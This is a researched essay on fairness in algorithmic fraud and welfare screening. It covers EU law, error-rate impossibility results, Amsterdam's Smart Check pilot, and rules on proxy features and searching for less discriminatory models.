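| Flagging benefit applications for fraud | Yes |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting fraud in loan applications | No |
| Checking for money laundering or terrorist financing | No, unless the system also assesses creditworthiness |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance | Yes |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for home and car insurance | No |

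The exception makes sense for a tool that examines documents for forgery. It is harder to defend for a model that estimates the risk of fraud from an applicant's postcode, since a wrongly suspected applicant may be refused a loan, just like an applicant with a low credit score. Yet both tools qualify if their main purpose is to detect fraud. The exception does not affect discrimination law, so the lender would still have to justify using postcode.

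The Act also covers only AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people. It would therefore probably not have covered DUO's fixed scoring rules, although they caused one of the clearest cases of indirect discrimination in Europe.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, good data, technical documentation and human oversight. A public body must also assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act lets developers process some sensitive data to look for bias. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as benefit screening, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

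The Commission's guidelines still appear to be a draft in early December 2026. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, finds no formal timetable. Even the final version will not bind the courts, but national regulators will probably follow it.

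### Decisions made without a human

Data protection law adds a separate limit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health.

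The Dutch framework treats fully automated risk profiling as prohibited outright. Given these exceptions, that is too broad for the EU as a whole, but it is closer to the law in the Netherlands, where the general exception for public tasks does not cover profiling.

An operator cannot avoid the rule just by having someone else make the final decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only supplied scores and that banks decided on loans. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. A fraud score that automatically stops someone's rent money would very likely count too, but one that only prompts an employee to look up an address probably would not, because the effect on the applicant is small.

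People can also ask how the system reached such a decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the operator must explain clearly which personal data it used and how. If the operator believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, such as the details of a fraud model, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

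Britain relaxed its version of the rule in February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, which does not include postcode. A British bank could therefore automatically refuse loans using a model that includes postcode without breaking this rule, but it could still breach the Equality Act.

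## Choosing which errors to equalise when abuse rates differ

An agency that has justified a feature in law still has to decide how to compare its mistakes across groups. It may want a flag to be right as often for foreigners as for citizens, or to flag honest foreigners no more often than honest citizens. If abuse is more common in one group, an imperfect system cannot do both while catching the same share of abuse in each. Amsterdam faced this conflict with Smart Check, its welfare screening model, although the conflict explains less of the model's failure than people often suppose.

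### Why the error rates cannot all match

The hit rate formula from the first example, *h* = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*), already links the base rate *b*, the share of abuse caught *s* and the false positive rate *f*. Dividing a group's wrong flags by its correct ones gives

(1 − *h*) ÷ *h* = (1 − *b*)*f* ÷ *bs*.

Solving for the false positive rate gives

*f* = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *h*)/*h* × *s*.

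In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to settle an argument about criminal justice. If two groups have the same hit rate and the system catches the same share of abuse in each, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rate must be higher in the group with the higher base rate. The exceptions are a system whose flags are never wrong and one that catches nobody.

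The invented system introduced earlier screened 100,000 applicants, of whom 1% were abusive. Suppose it also screens a second group of 100,000, of whom 2% are abusive. The table shows three ways to match two of the first group's rates in the second group, and what happens to the remaining rate in each case.

| | Abusers caught | Honest people flagged | Hit rate | Share of abuse caught | False positive rate |
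|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 600 | 2,970 | 16.8% | 60% | 3% |
| Second group, hit rate differs | 1,200 | 2,940 | 29.0% | 60% | 3% |
| Second group, false positive rate differs | 1,200 | 5,940 | 16.8% | 60% | 6.1% |
| Second group, share caught differs | 594 | 2,940 | 16.8% | 29.7% | 3% |

To equalise the hit rate without catching less abuse, the system has to flag 3,000 more honest people in the second group. No office would do this on purpose, but one with poorer data about the second group could easily do it by accident, and could then truthfully report that its flags were equally reliable for both groups.

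Chouldechova settled an argument about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The company behind the tool replied that its high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups had to make some kind of error more often for one group than for the other.

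### The same problem with scores

Many systems produce a score before anyone decides where to set the threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that such scores might meet:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 0.2, 20% are abusive, and likewise for every other score.
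- Balance for honest people: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance for abusive people: their average score is the same in both groups.

Calibration removes a reason for officials to treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their group. Without balance for honest people, honest members of one group get higher scores on average than honest members of another, though they have done nothing to deserve them.

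Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the system predicts perfectly. A short proof uses averages. Let *x* be the average score of honest people and *y* the average score of abusive people, and suppose both are the same across groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate *b*, so *b* = *by* + (1 − *b*)*x*. This rearranges to *b*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *b*)*x*. Two different base rates can satisfy that equation with the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means every honest person scores 0 and every abusive person scores 1.

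Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. An office could then meet them by giving everyone the same score, which would be useless for screening. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The result applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the model with caseworkers does not avoid it.

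### Smart Check's errors by nationality

Lighthouse Reports published the original Smart Check model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The first four rows of the table are its figures, and the last three are calculated from them. For example, dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants who were honest, and subtracting that share from 100% gives the base rate.

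| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Implied base rate | about 60% | about 47% |
| Implied share of "investigation-worthy" cases caught | about 59% | about 44% |
| Implied false positives per 100 missed cases | about 73 | about 52 |

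The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and it was far more likely to flag an honest non-Dutch applicant than an honest Dutch one. But its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong than its flags on non-Dutch applicants. A defender of the model could cite the second row, and a critic could cite any of the other published rows.

Most of the gap in false positive rates came from the difference in base rates, which were 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. By the identity, if the model's flags had been right equally often in both groups and it had caught the same share of cases in each, the false positive rate would have been about 67% higher for non-Dutch applicants. It was actually 70% higher. The model caught a larger share of the cases among non-Dutch applicants, which raised their false positive rate, but its flags on them were also more often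 right, which lowered it by almost as much.

These base rates do not mean that half of Amsterdam's applicants cheat. The city gave Lighthouse Reports results for three datasets: past investigations used to train and test the model, applications from a trial without consequences, and the live pilot. The newsroom attributes the figures to "the original model" without naming the dataset. The high base rates resemble those in the training data, where caseworkers had labelled more than half the cases investigation-worthy. But the ratio of 1.29 between the two false positive shares matches the 30% gap that Lighthouse Reports found in the trial.

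If the figures come from the training data, the "honest" people in them are mostly people officials had already found suspicious enough to investigate, so an ordinary honest applicant might face a much lower risk than 44%. The labels also came from human judgement, so if officials were quicker to find abuse in a foreigner's file, some of the 60% were honest too. If one in ten of the flags counted as correct for non-Dutch applicants was really a mistake, the false positive share for that group would be about 21%.

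### Why Amsterdam chose the false positive share

Amsterdam wanted to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of all applicants in a group who are both honest and flagged. It reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong because it thought that measure had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable groups.

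Another team at the City of Amsterdam chose differently when testing a model that helps officials decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate first. It reasoned that a visit burdens the resident, so it was most concerned about people who had done nothing wrong. It therefore aimed for equal false positive rates, meaning that if neighbours report two residents and neither is breaking the rules, both should have the same chance of a visit.

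The two measures are related, since the false positive share equals *f*(1 − *b*). If Smart Check had given both groups a false positive share of 15%, honest non-Dutch applicants would still have faced a false positive rate of about 37%, compared with 28% for honest Dutch ones. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were recorded as honest, so the false positives would have been spread over a smaller part of that group. The holiday-rental team's reasoning seems better to me here than the welfare team's, because an honest applicant gains nothing from belonging to a group with many dishonest members.

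When abuse is rare, though, the choice hardly matters. With base rates of 4% and 2%, equal false positive shares would leave the false positive rates only about 2% apart in relative terms. The false positive share is also easier to measure, because an agency needs to know only how many people applied and how many of its flags were wrong. Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applicants were honest.

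### From the first tests to the live pilot

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the city's investigations of welfare applications found no wrongdoing. Officials hoped a model would flag fewer people and find more errors. They projected that it would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

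The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, using a type of model designed to show how each feature affects the score. One feature was the number of addresses on file. The developers left out nationality and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode, and they dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients. The council still wanted the city to abandon the project, arguing in March 2022 that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

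For its first realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. Measured by false positive share, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city took the unusual step of testing its caseworkers too, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women more often than men.

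The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Cases that merited investigation counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. The team did the reverse for cases that did not merit investigation.

Suppose the data contain 500 people from each group, and 300 of the non-Western applicants and 200 of the Western ones are labelled investigation-worthy. The usual version of the method counts each labelled non-Western case as 0.83 of a case and each labelled Western one as 1.25, so both groups contribute a weighted total of 250. A feature then no longer predicts the label merely because it is common among non-Western applicants. This removes an error if the original difference came from biased labels. If the difference was real, the weighting teaches the model something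 false in order to protect honest non-Western applicants.

On the older applications, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time stay-at-home parents more often than other people, and after reweighting, that gap was even wider.

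The live pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Municipality of Amsterdam, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more applications than the old process had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

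Some staff wanted another year to improve the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's welfare policy, told the council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city shelved the whole project in the autumn of 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

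### What the theorem does not explain

The identity explains why the original model could not have had equal hit rates, false positive rates and shares caught for groups with different recorded base rates, but not why the direction of the bias changed, why the number of investigations rose or why the model did no better than caseworkers.

The rise in investigations probably had a simpler cause. Cases that merited investigation were far more common in the training data than among real applicants, so a score of 0.56, the city's threshold, indicated a much lower chance of meriting investigation for a new application than it had in training. That score corresponds to odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Caseworkers had flagged 7% of beneficiaries. If 50% of training cases but only 7% of new applications merited investigation, and nothing else had changed, the odds for an application that only just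 crossed the threshold would be 1.27 × 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.1 to 1, which is roughly a 9% chance. To restore a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

This calculation is rough because the 7% is a share of cases that officials flagged, not a measured base rate. Still, it supports Lighthouse Reports' judgement that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have led to fewer wrongful investigations but might not have fixed the bias.

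The reversal is harder to explain. The team had fitted its correction to past cases and checked it on applications that were more than a year old by the time of the pilot. If the difference between nationalities was smaller among the new applicants, the correction would have gone too far and shifted wrongful flags onto Dutch people. That seems plausible for nationality, but the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city had not tried to correct it. Something else must therefore have contributed, such as a change in who was applying or in how investigators judged the files.

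Chance may also have contributed to the gap, since 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The staff who wanted a longer trial had good reason, but it would have exposed more people to investigation based on a model that was not working.

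### Improving several measures at once

The theorem only rules out making all the measures equal across groups. When a system has large gaps on every measure, it is often possible to reduce all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' comparison of correcting Smart Check to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Nor does it support the claim by the city's holiday-rental team that improving all measures at once is impossible.

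Suppose an office screens 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 10% of the first group and 20% of the second are committing abuse. At first it relies partly on how well people write Dutch, which mostly flags additional honest members of the second group. It then drops that feature and compares declared wages with tax records instead.

| | First group, before | Second group, before | Gap, before | First group, after | Second group, after | Gap, after |
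|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusers caught | 60 | 100 | | 70 | 140 | |
| Honest people flagged | 90 | 240 | | 45 | 80 | |
| Flag rate | 15% | 34% | 19 points | 11.5% | 22% | 10.5 points |
| Hit rate | 40% | 29% | 11 points | 61% | 64% | 3 points |
| Share of abuse caught | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 70% | 70% | none |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| False positive share | 9% | 24% | 15 points | 4.5% | 8% | 3.5 points |

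Every gap shrinks, and the office catches more abuse in both groups while flagging fewer honest people. The remaining differences are consistent with the theorem. An official who believed the whack-a-mole claim might never look for such a change, or dismiss the gaps in the "before" columns as mathematically unavoidable.

The claim is closer to the truth when an office keeps the same evidence and changes only whom it flags. Smart Check's flags were already more reliable for non-Dutch applicants. To flag fewer honest non-Dutch applicants, the city in effect had to demand stronger evidence against that group, which would tend to make those flags even more reliable. That is probably why the gap in wrong flags widened after reweighting. Better features might have avoided this trade-off, but the city changed only the weights.

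### Does an unequal false positive rate show unfairness?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which of these measures are relevant to fairness. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) argues that a perfectly fair prediction can fail nearly all of them. In his example, each person has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads.

Suppose two rooms each hold 20 people, and each person flips a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads. In the first room, half the coins have an 80% chance and half have a 20% chance. In the second, half have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance. Someone reads the labels and predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%. In a typical round, ten coins land heads in each room, but the predictor wrongly predicts heads for about two of the ten people whose coins land tails in the first room and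 about four of the ten in the second. Predictions of heads are right 80% of the time in the first room and 60% in the second.

The predictor used the best possible information about every coin and ignored the rooms, so it is hard to see whom it treated unfairly. Yet one room's false positive rate is twice the other's, even though their base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that, of the common statistical measures, only calibration within groups could plausibly be necessary for fairness.

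Robert Long similarly argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. A group's false positive rate is the share of its innocent members who are wrongly flagged. It rises if more of those members have cases that look borderline, even when an official judges everyone by the same standard. An innocent person can complain that the standard is too low or the evidence poor, but it is less clear that they can complain because other innocent people in their group also have borderline cases.

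In *People Are Not Coins* (2022), Viganò and colleagues reply to Hedden that the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a fraud score describes how often other people with similar features have been abusive. They argue that this difference matters morally, so a measure that is unnecessary for fairness in the coin example may still be necessary when institutions judge people by data about others. The objection has force in fraud screening because the office does not know an applicant's true chance of cheating. It chooses which features to collect, and these may separate honest from dishonest citizens well but do little to separate honest from dishonest foreigners.

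Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel share some of Hedden's doubts. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), they argue that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so unequal rates do not by themselves show that a decision-maker applied a double standard. Comparing hit rates has a similar flaw. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone, chosen by weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

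They also think calibration is insufficient, because an institution can produce calibrated scores while ignoring useful information. Suppose 4% of applicants in one postcode and 2% in another are abusive, and an office scores people by postcode alone. Its scores are calibrated, since 4% of the people who score 4% are abusive. But if payslips already in its files would clear most of the honest applicants in the first postcode, the office is imposing checks on them for no good reason. If most of them belong to a minority, the office could ignore the payslips deliberately to harm that minority.

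Deborah Hellman defends a version of error-rate comparison in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what an official should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how the official acts. She therefore compares groups by the ratio of false positives to false negatives. An office that accepts many wrongful flags to avoid missing one abuser is giving little weight to honest people's interests. If it accepts more wrongful flags per avoided miss in one group than in another, it may be giving the first group's interests less weight.

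Critics can answer that this ratio, too, depends on how many people in each group fall just above or just below the threshold. Hellman accepts that a difference in the ratio does not amount to unfairness, but treats it as a reason to suspect unfairness and look for the cause. It can be useful for this even if it sometimes occurs without unfairness. The disagreement with Hedden is therefore narrower than it first appears, because Hedden denies only that fair predictions require equal error rates.

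### When a flag leads to an investigation

Hedden and Long would not take the gap between Smart Check's false positive rates of 44% and 26% as proof that the model wronged anyone. They would want to know whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. The published totals cannot be used to check this because they count everyone above the threshold together. The unequal hit rates therefore do not settle the question, and equal ones would not have settled it either.

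Corbett-Davies and Goel's approach requires the city to decide how bad a wrongful investigation is. Under the rule set out earlier, a threshold of 0.56 makes sense if wrongly investigating an honest applicant does about 1.3 times as much harm as catching a faulty application does good. But if an application at the threshold had only a 9% chance of meriting investigation, the city was acting as though the harm were about a tenth of the benefit. That is a serious fault, and a comparison between groups could miss it completely if the model treats every group alike.

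Applying a single threshold also means assuming that an investigation harms everyone equally. It may do more harm to someone whom a bank and a visa office have already stopped for similar reasons, or to a parent who cannot pay the rent while their application is on hold. An agency could respond by making investigations gentler or quicker for everyone. Setting a higher threshold for one ethnic group instead would generally be unlawful.

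Hellman's measure would have given the city a reason to look more closely. For every 100 cases it missed in each group, the original model wrongly flagged about 73 non-Dutch applicants but 52 Dutch ones. The number of addresses on file might be one cause. Someone who has recently arrived in Amsterdam may have moved between temporary rooms several times, and those moves might raise their risk score. The city could have removed that feature and measured the effect on both the errors and the number of faulty applications found.

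For a system that triggers investigations, the false positive rate therefore seems the best place to start, because it is an honest person's average chance of being investigated. Chouldechova showed that when a flag leads to a heavier penalty, the average penalties for innocent members of two groups differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a home visit does €200 of harm, Smart Check's figures imply an average harm of €88 for each honest non-Dutch applicant and €52 for each honest Dutch one. The harm is the same whether the gap comes from prejudice, poor data or a real difference in base rates.

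The cause of the gap still determines what the agency should do. If the gap comes from a feature that adds little to prediction, the agency should drop the feature. If the gap remains after the agency has removed such features, checked the labels and collected better evidence, forcing the rates to match may mean ignoring good evidence against some people or investigating others on poor evidence. Making the investigation less harmful would usually be better.

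Equal error rates do not make a feature acceptable, however. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) from the City of Amsterdam lists "procedural harm" separately from unequal errors. A system causes this harm when it bases a decision on a characteristic that should not count, even if it is predictive. A benefit office could add risk points for foreign nationality, then subtract points for another trait common among foreigners until the false positive rates matched. It would still be treating every foreign applicant's nationality as grounds for suspicion.

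## Writing the rule on which features may be used

An agency that doesn't want nationality to influence whom it suspects needs a rule about features as well as a target for errors. The rule can ban a feature, require a justification for using it, or limit what happens to the people it flags. It can also cap the difference in outcomes between groups or require the agency to search for a fairer model. One restriction is seldom enough. For example, deleting nationality from a model leaves its proxies in place and may even create a new one.

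### How deleting a trait creates a proxy

Suppose 3% of applicants in group G commit abuse, compared with 1% of other applicants. Postcodes X and Y have 10,000 applicants each, and G makes up 80% of applicants in X and 20% in Y. Where people live doesn't affect whether they commit abuse, so these rates are the same in both postcodes.

A model trained on group and postcode scores G members at 3% and everyone else at 1%, and gives postcode no weight. If the developers remove G and retrain the model, it scores applicants by the abuse rate in their postcode, which is 2.6% in X (0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 1%) and 1.4% in Y. Postcode is now a proxy for G. An applicant in X who doesn't belong to G gets a score of 2.6%, although the true rate for such people is 1%.

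Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that removes such proxy effects. The developers train a model *f*(*x*, *g*) on the group *g* and the other features *x*. They then score every applicant as if the group were unknown, by averaging over the groups according to their share of all applicants:

*s*(*x*) = Σ P(*g*) *f*(*x*, *g*).

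G makes up half of all applicants, so the score in both postcodes is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 2%. The calculation has to use shares from the whole population, because each postcode's own shares would give 2.6% and 1.4% again.

The table shows what happens if the office checks the 2,000 applicants with the highest scores, choosing by lot where scores are equal.

| Model | Score in X | Score in Y | Abusers found | Honest G members checked | Honest others checked |
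|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses G | 3% for G, 1% for others | 3% for G, 1% for others | 60 | 1,940 | 0 |
| Trained without G | 2.6% | 1.4% | 52 | 1,552 | 396 |
| Trained with G, then averaged | 2% | 2% | 40 | 970 | 990 |

The averaged model does no better than chance here, and finds 12 fewer abusers than the model trained without G. The gap is this large because postcode has no predictive value here beyond its correlation with G. Suppose instead that a fraud ring raises everyone's abuse rate in X by one percentage point. A model trained without G then scores X at 3.6% and Y at 1.4%, while the averaged model scores them at 3% and 2%. The averaged model keeps only the one-point difference caused by the ring, whereas a ban on postcode would remove the whole difference.

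The smaller weight changes who gets checked only if the score also contains other evidence. If postcode were the only feature, X would still rank above Y. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) tested a similar method, which trains a model with the sensitive feature and then hides it, and found accuracy close to that of an unrestricted model.

Averaging removes the effect of some labelling errors but not others. If investigators wrongly record abuse among G members at the same extra rate everywhere, the error goes into the weight on G and averaging removes it. If they are harsher on everyone in X, the error goes into the weight on postcode and stays there.

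The main legal risk is that developers need to know each person's group to train the model. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a US fintech lender, concludes that including race and gender in risk models could correct errors in the scores but would violate fair lending laws. An averaged score is easier to defend, because two applicants who differ only in race get the same result. But the developers still used race to decide how much weight to give postcode, and a court might call that disparate treatment.

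In the EU, an agency also needs a legal basis for processing data on ethnicity. The Dutch national statistics office can sometimes study differences between groups for Dutch organisations without identifying anyone, according to College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*. Using G only to test a finished model is generally safer than training the model on G.

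### Lists of forbidden proxies

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), based on 35 interviews with people in and around the industry, reports that US lenders often sort possible features into red, yellow and green lists. Lenders exclude red features from their models, analyse yellow ones further and accept green ones because they have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Reviewers also look for features that correlate strongly with a protected trait. With such lists, developers know what they may use before they build anything. The lists may be enough for a system of fixed rules like DUO's.

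A rule on which features may be used is less effective for a model that learns from data. Weerts (2026) warns in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that if the label is associated with ethnicity, an accurate model will reproduce the association even after developers remove the obvious proxies.

Removing a proxy can also increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation in which the outcome depended mainly on whether two features matched, and each feature was associated with the protected group. Removing one feature and retraining the model raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

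A rule can cover such combinations by defining "proxy" instead of listing examples. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines a proxy as any part of a model that influences the output and is associated with the protected trait. This definition excludes a feature that correlates with ethnicity but barely affects the score. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) restricts only some proxies and relies on human judgement to decide which uses are inappropriate. Such judgement seems unavoidable because some proxies, such as income, also determine entitlement.

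*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how much proxy power a feature may have. A cap would be easy to apply, but it would treat a useful feature and a useless one alike if both were equally strong proxies.

In *Principes voor profilering* (2026), the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) goes further than any list of features. It calls on the government to stop data-driven profiling and instead check people at random or check everyone. This would remove the problem of proxies, but by DUO's figures, random checks found misuse only about a tenth as often as its profile did. Checking everyone is more practical when software can do it cheaply, such as by comparing declared wages with tax records.

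### Requiring a reason for each feature

A rule can instead admit a feature only if the agency can explain what connects it to abuse. Weerts argues that Dutch law already requires an agency that wants to justify a feature's unequal effects to show that the feature is substantively relevant to the decision. Such a rule would have kept type of education out of DUO's profile unless DUO could explain why vocational students would cheat more. It would also give applicants an explanation they could dispute.

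People are good at inventing reasons for using a feature, and they disagree about which ones are convincing. Weerts gives the example of cash: some people consider its use a proportionate risk factor, while others think it is too weakly linked to fraud because many honest people use it. Even a plausible reason may not be enough. DUO's distance rule predicted misuse but was too closely tied to migration background.

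An agency can guard against invented reasons for using a feature by requiring a testable prediction. If students who live near their parents misuse the grant because they never moved out, distance should predict misuse much less well among students whose bank statements show regular rent payments. If it predicts misuse just as well, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Computer scientists have tried to define causal connection exactly. Under a counterfactual definition, a score is fair if the same person would have received it as a member of another group. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) instead proposes that a proxy must have no overall influence on the prediction, including any influence through other features.

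Suppose bad postal delivery in postcode X causes applicants there to miss, on average, half a letter more each year, and the score adds two points for each missed letter. Living in X then adds one point on average, even if postcode isn't an input. To cancel this effect, the model has to subtract a point from everyone in X, which requires postcode as an input. An outright ban on postcode would therefore prohibit the correction.

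Both definitions require a causal model of how the features affect one another, and the data often fit several such models. For ethnicity, it is also unclear what the comparison should change. Changing only an applicant's name leaves their schooling, first language and neighbourhood unchanged, but changing those too would give them a different life, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved in it.

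Rose (2022) points out that scholars now see race as a social construct, yet most empirical research on discrimination treats it like any other individual characteristic. Rose argues that researchers need to measure differences in how people are perceived instead of relying on recorded race. A rule is therefore easier to defend if it specifies what a test must change, such as a name or an address, and makes no claim about what would happen if the applicant's ethnicity changed.

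### Limiting the check and capping the gap

Another kind of rule allows a feature to trigger a light check, such as a request for one document, but never a refusal, a stopped payment or a home visit. This limits the harm to honest people and detects more fraud and abuse than a ban would. It suits features that are weak evidence but useful for deciding where to look. But it cannot make a score based on nationality lawful, because an extra check is already worse treatment.

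The rule should say what happens if the applicant doesn't reply, so that a light check doesn't turn into a refusal. For example, the office could try to reach the applicant another way and then decide the claim on the evidence it would require from anyone else. The office should also keep the results of these checks out of the training data, or correct for them, to avoid a feedback loop.

A cap on the gap between groups applies to the results instead. It can catch combinations of proxies that nobody thought to list, and an auditor can apply it without understanding the model. But an agency can comply without helping anyone. Suppose it wrongly flags 600 of 10,000 honest foreigners (6%) and 2,700 of 90,000 honest citizens (3%), and the cap limits the higher rate to 1.5 times the lower one. The agency could meet the cap by flagging another 900 honest citizens, which would raise their rate to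 4%.

Weerts calls this levelling down and recommends finding the cause of a gap before trying to close it. None of the 14 Dutch data professionals interviewed for the study reported using technical methods that force groups' rates together. A cap probably works best as a trigger for investigation. If the gap exceeds it, the agency has to find out which features or labels are responsible and may not close the gap by flagging more honest people from the other group.

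### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that organisations should have to look for a fairer model before they deploy one. They rely on model multiplicity, the finding that many models can be equally accurate overall but make different predictions about individuals and groups. For example, two fraud models might each find 150 abusers in 1,000 checks, while one directs 450 of those checks at a minority and the other directs 300. A developer who measures only accuracy has no reason to choose the model that checks the minority less.

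*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* would leave producing alternatives to the people who sue, provided they get data for testing. That is unlikely to work for benefit screening, because hardly anyone whose payment arrived a day late will hire an expert to retrain a model. The agency already tries different versions of a model during development, so it can compare their effects on groups with little extra work.

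The hardest part is agreeing on when an alternative is good enough. Upstart, a US company that assesses loan applicants with machine learning, let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. By searching combinations of the existing features and adjusting the training settings, it found several models with smaller gaps whose performance fell within the uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would make its model unacceptably less accurate. The rule should therefore set the acceptable loss before the search for alternatives begins, for instance at 2% of the abusive cases found.

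The rule also needs to specify when a developer may stop searching for a less discriminatory model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost *c* of training another model with the value *b* of narrowing the gap by one unit. The developer may stop once the expected improvement falls below *c* ÷ *b*. If training costs €200 and the agency values each percentage point at €10,000, the developer may stop when it expects another model to narrow the gap by less than 0.02 percentage points.

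The developer doesn't know the expected improvement, so the method calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. In tests on credit and housing data, training about 60 models reduced the gain from training another to hundredths of a percent. This result applies only to retraining with the same procedure, so an agency that has trained 60 models on biased labels still has to fix the labels.

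A model that looks fairer in development may not be fairer on new applicants. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that someone can nearly always construct a rule that looks excellent on existing records, for instance by memorising the right answer for each past applicant, but such a rule would be useless for new applicants.

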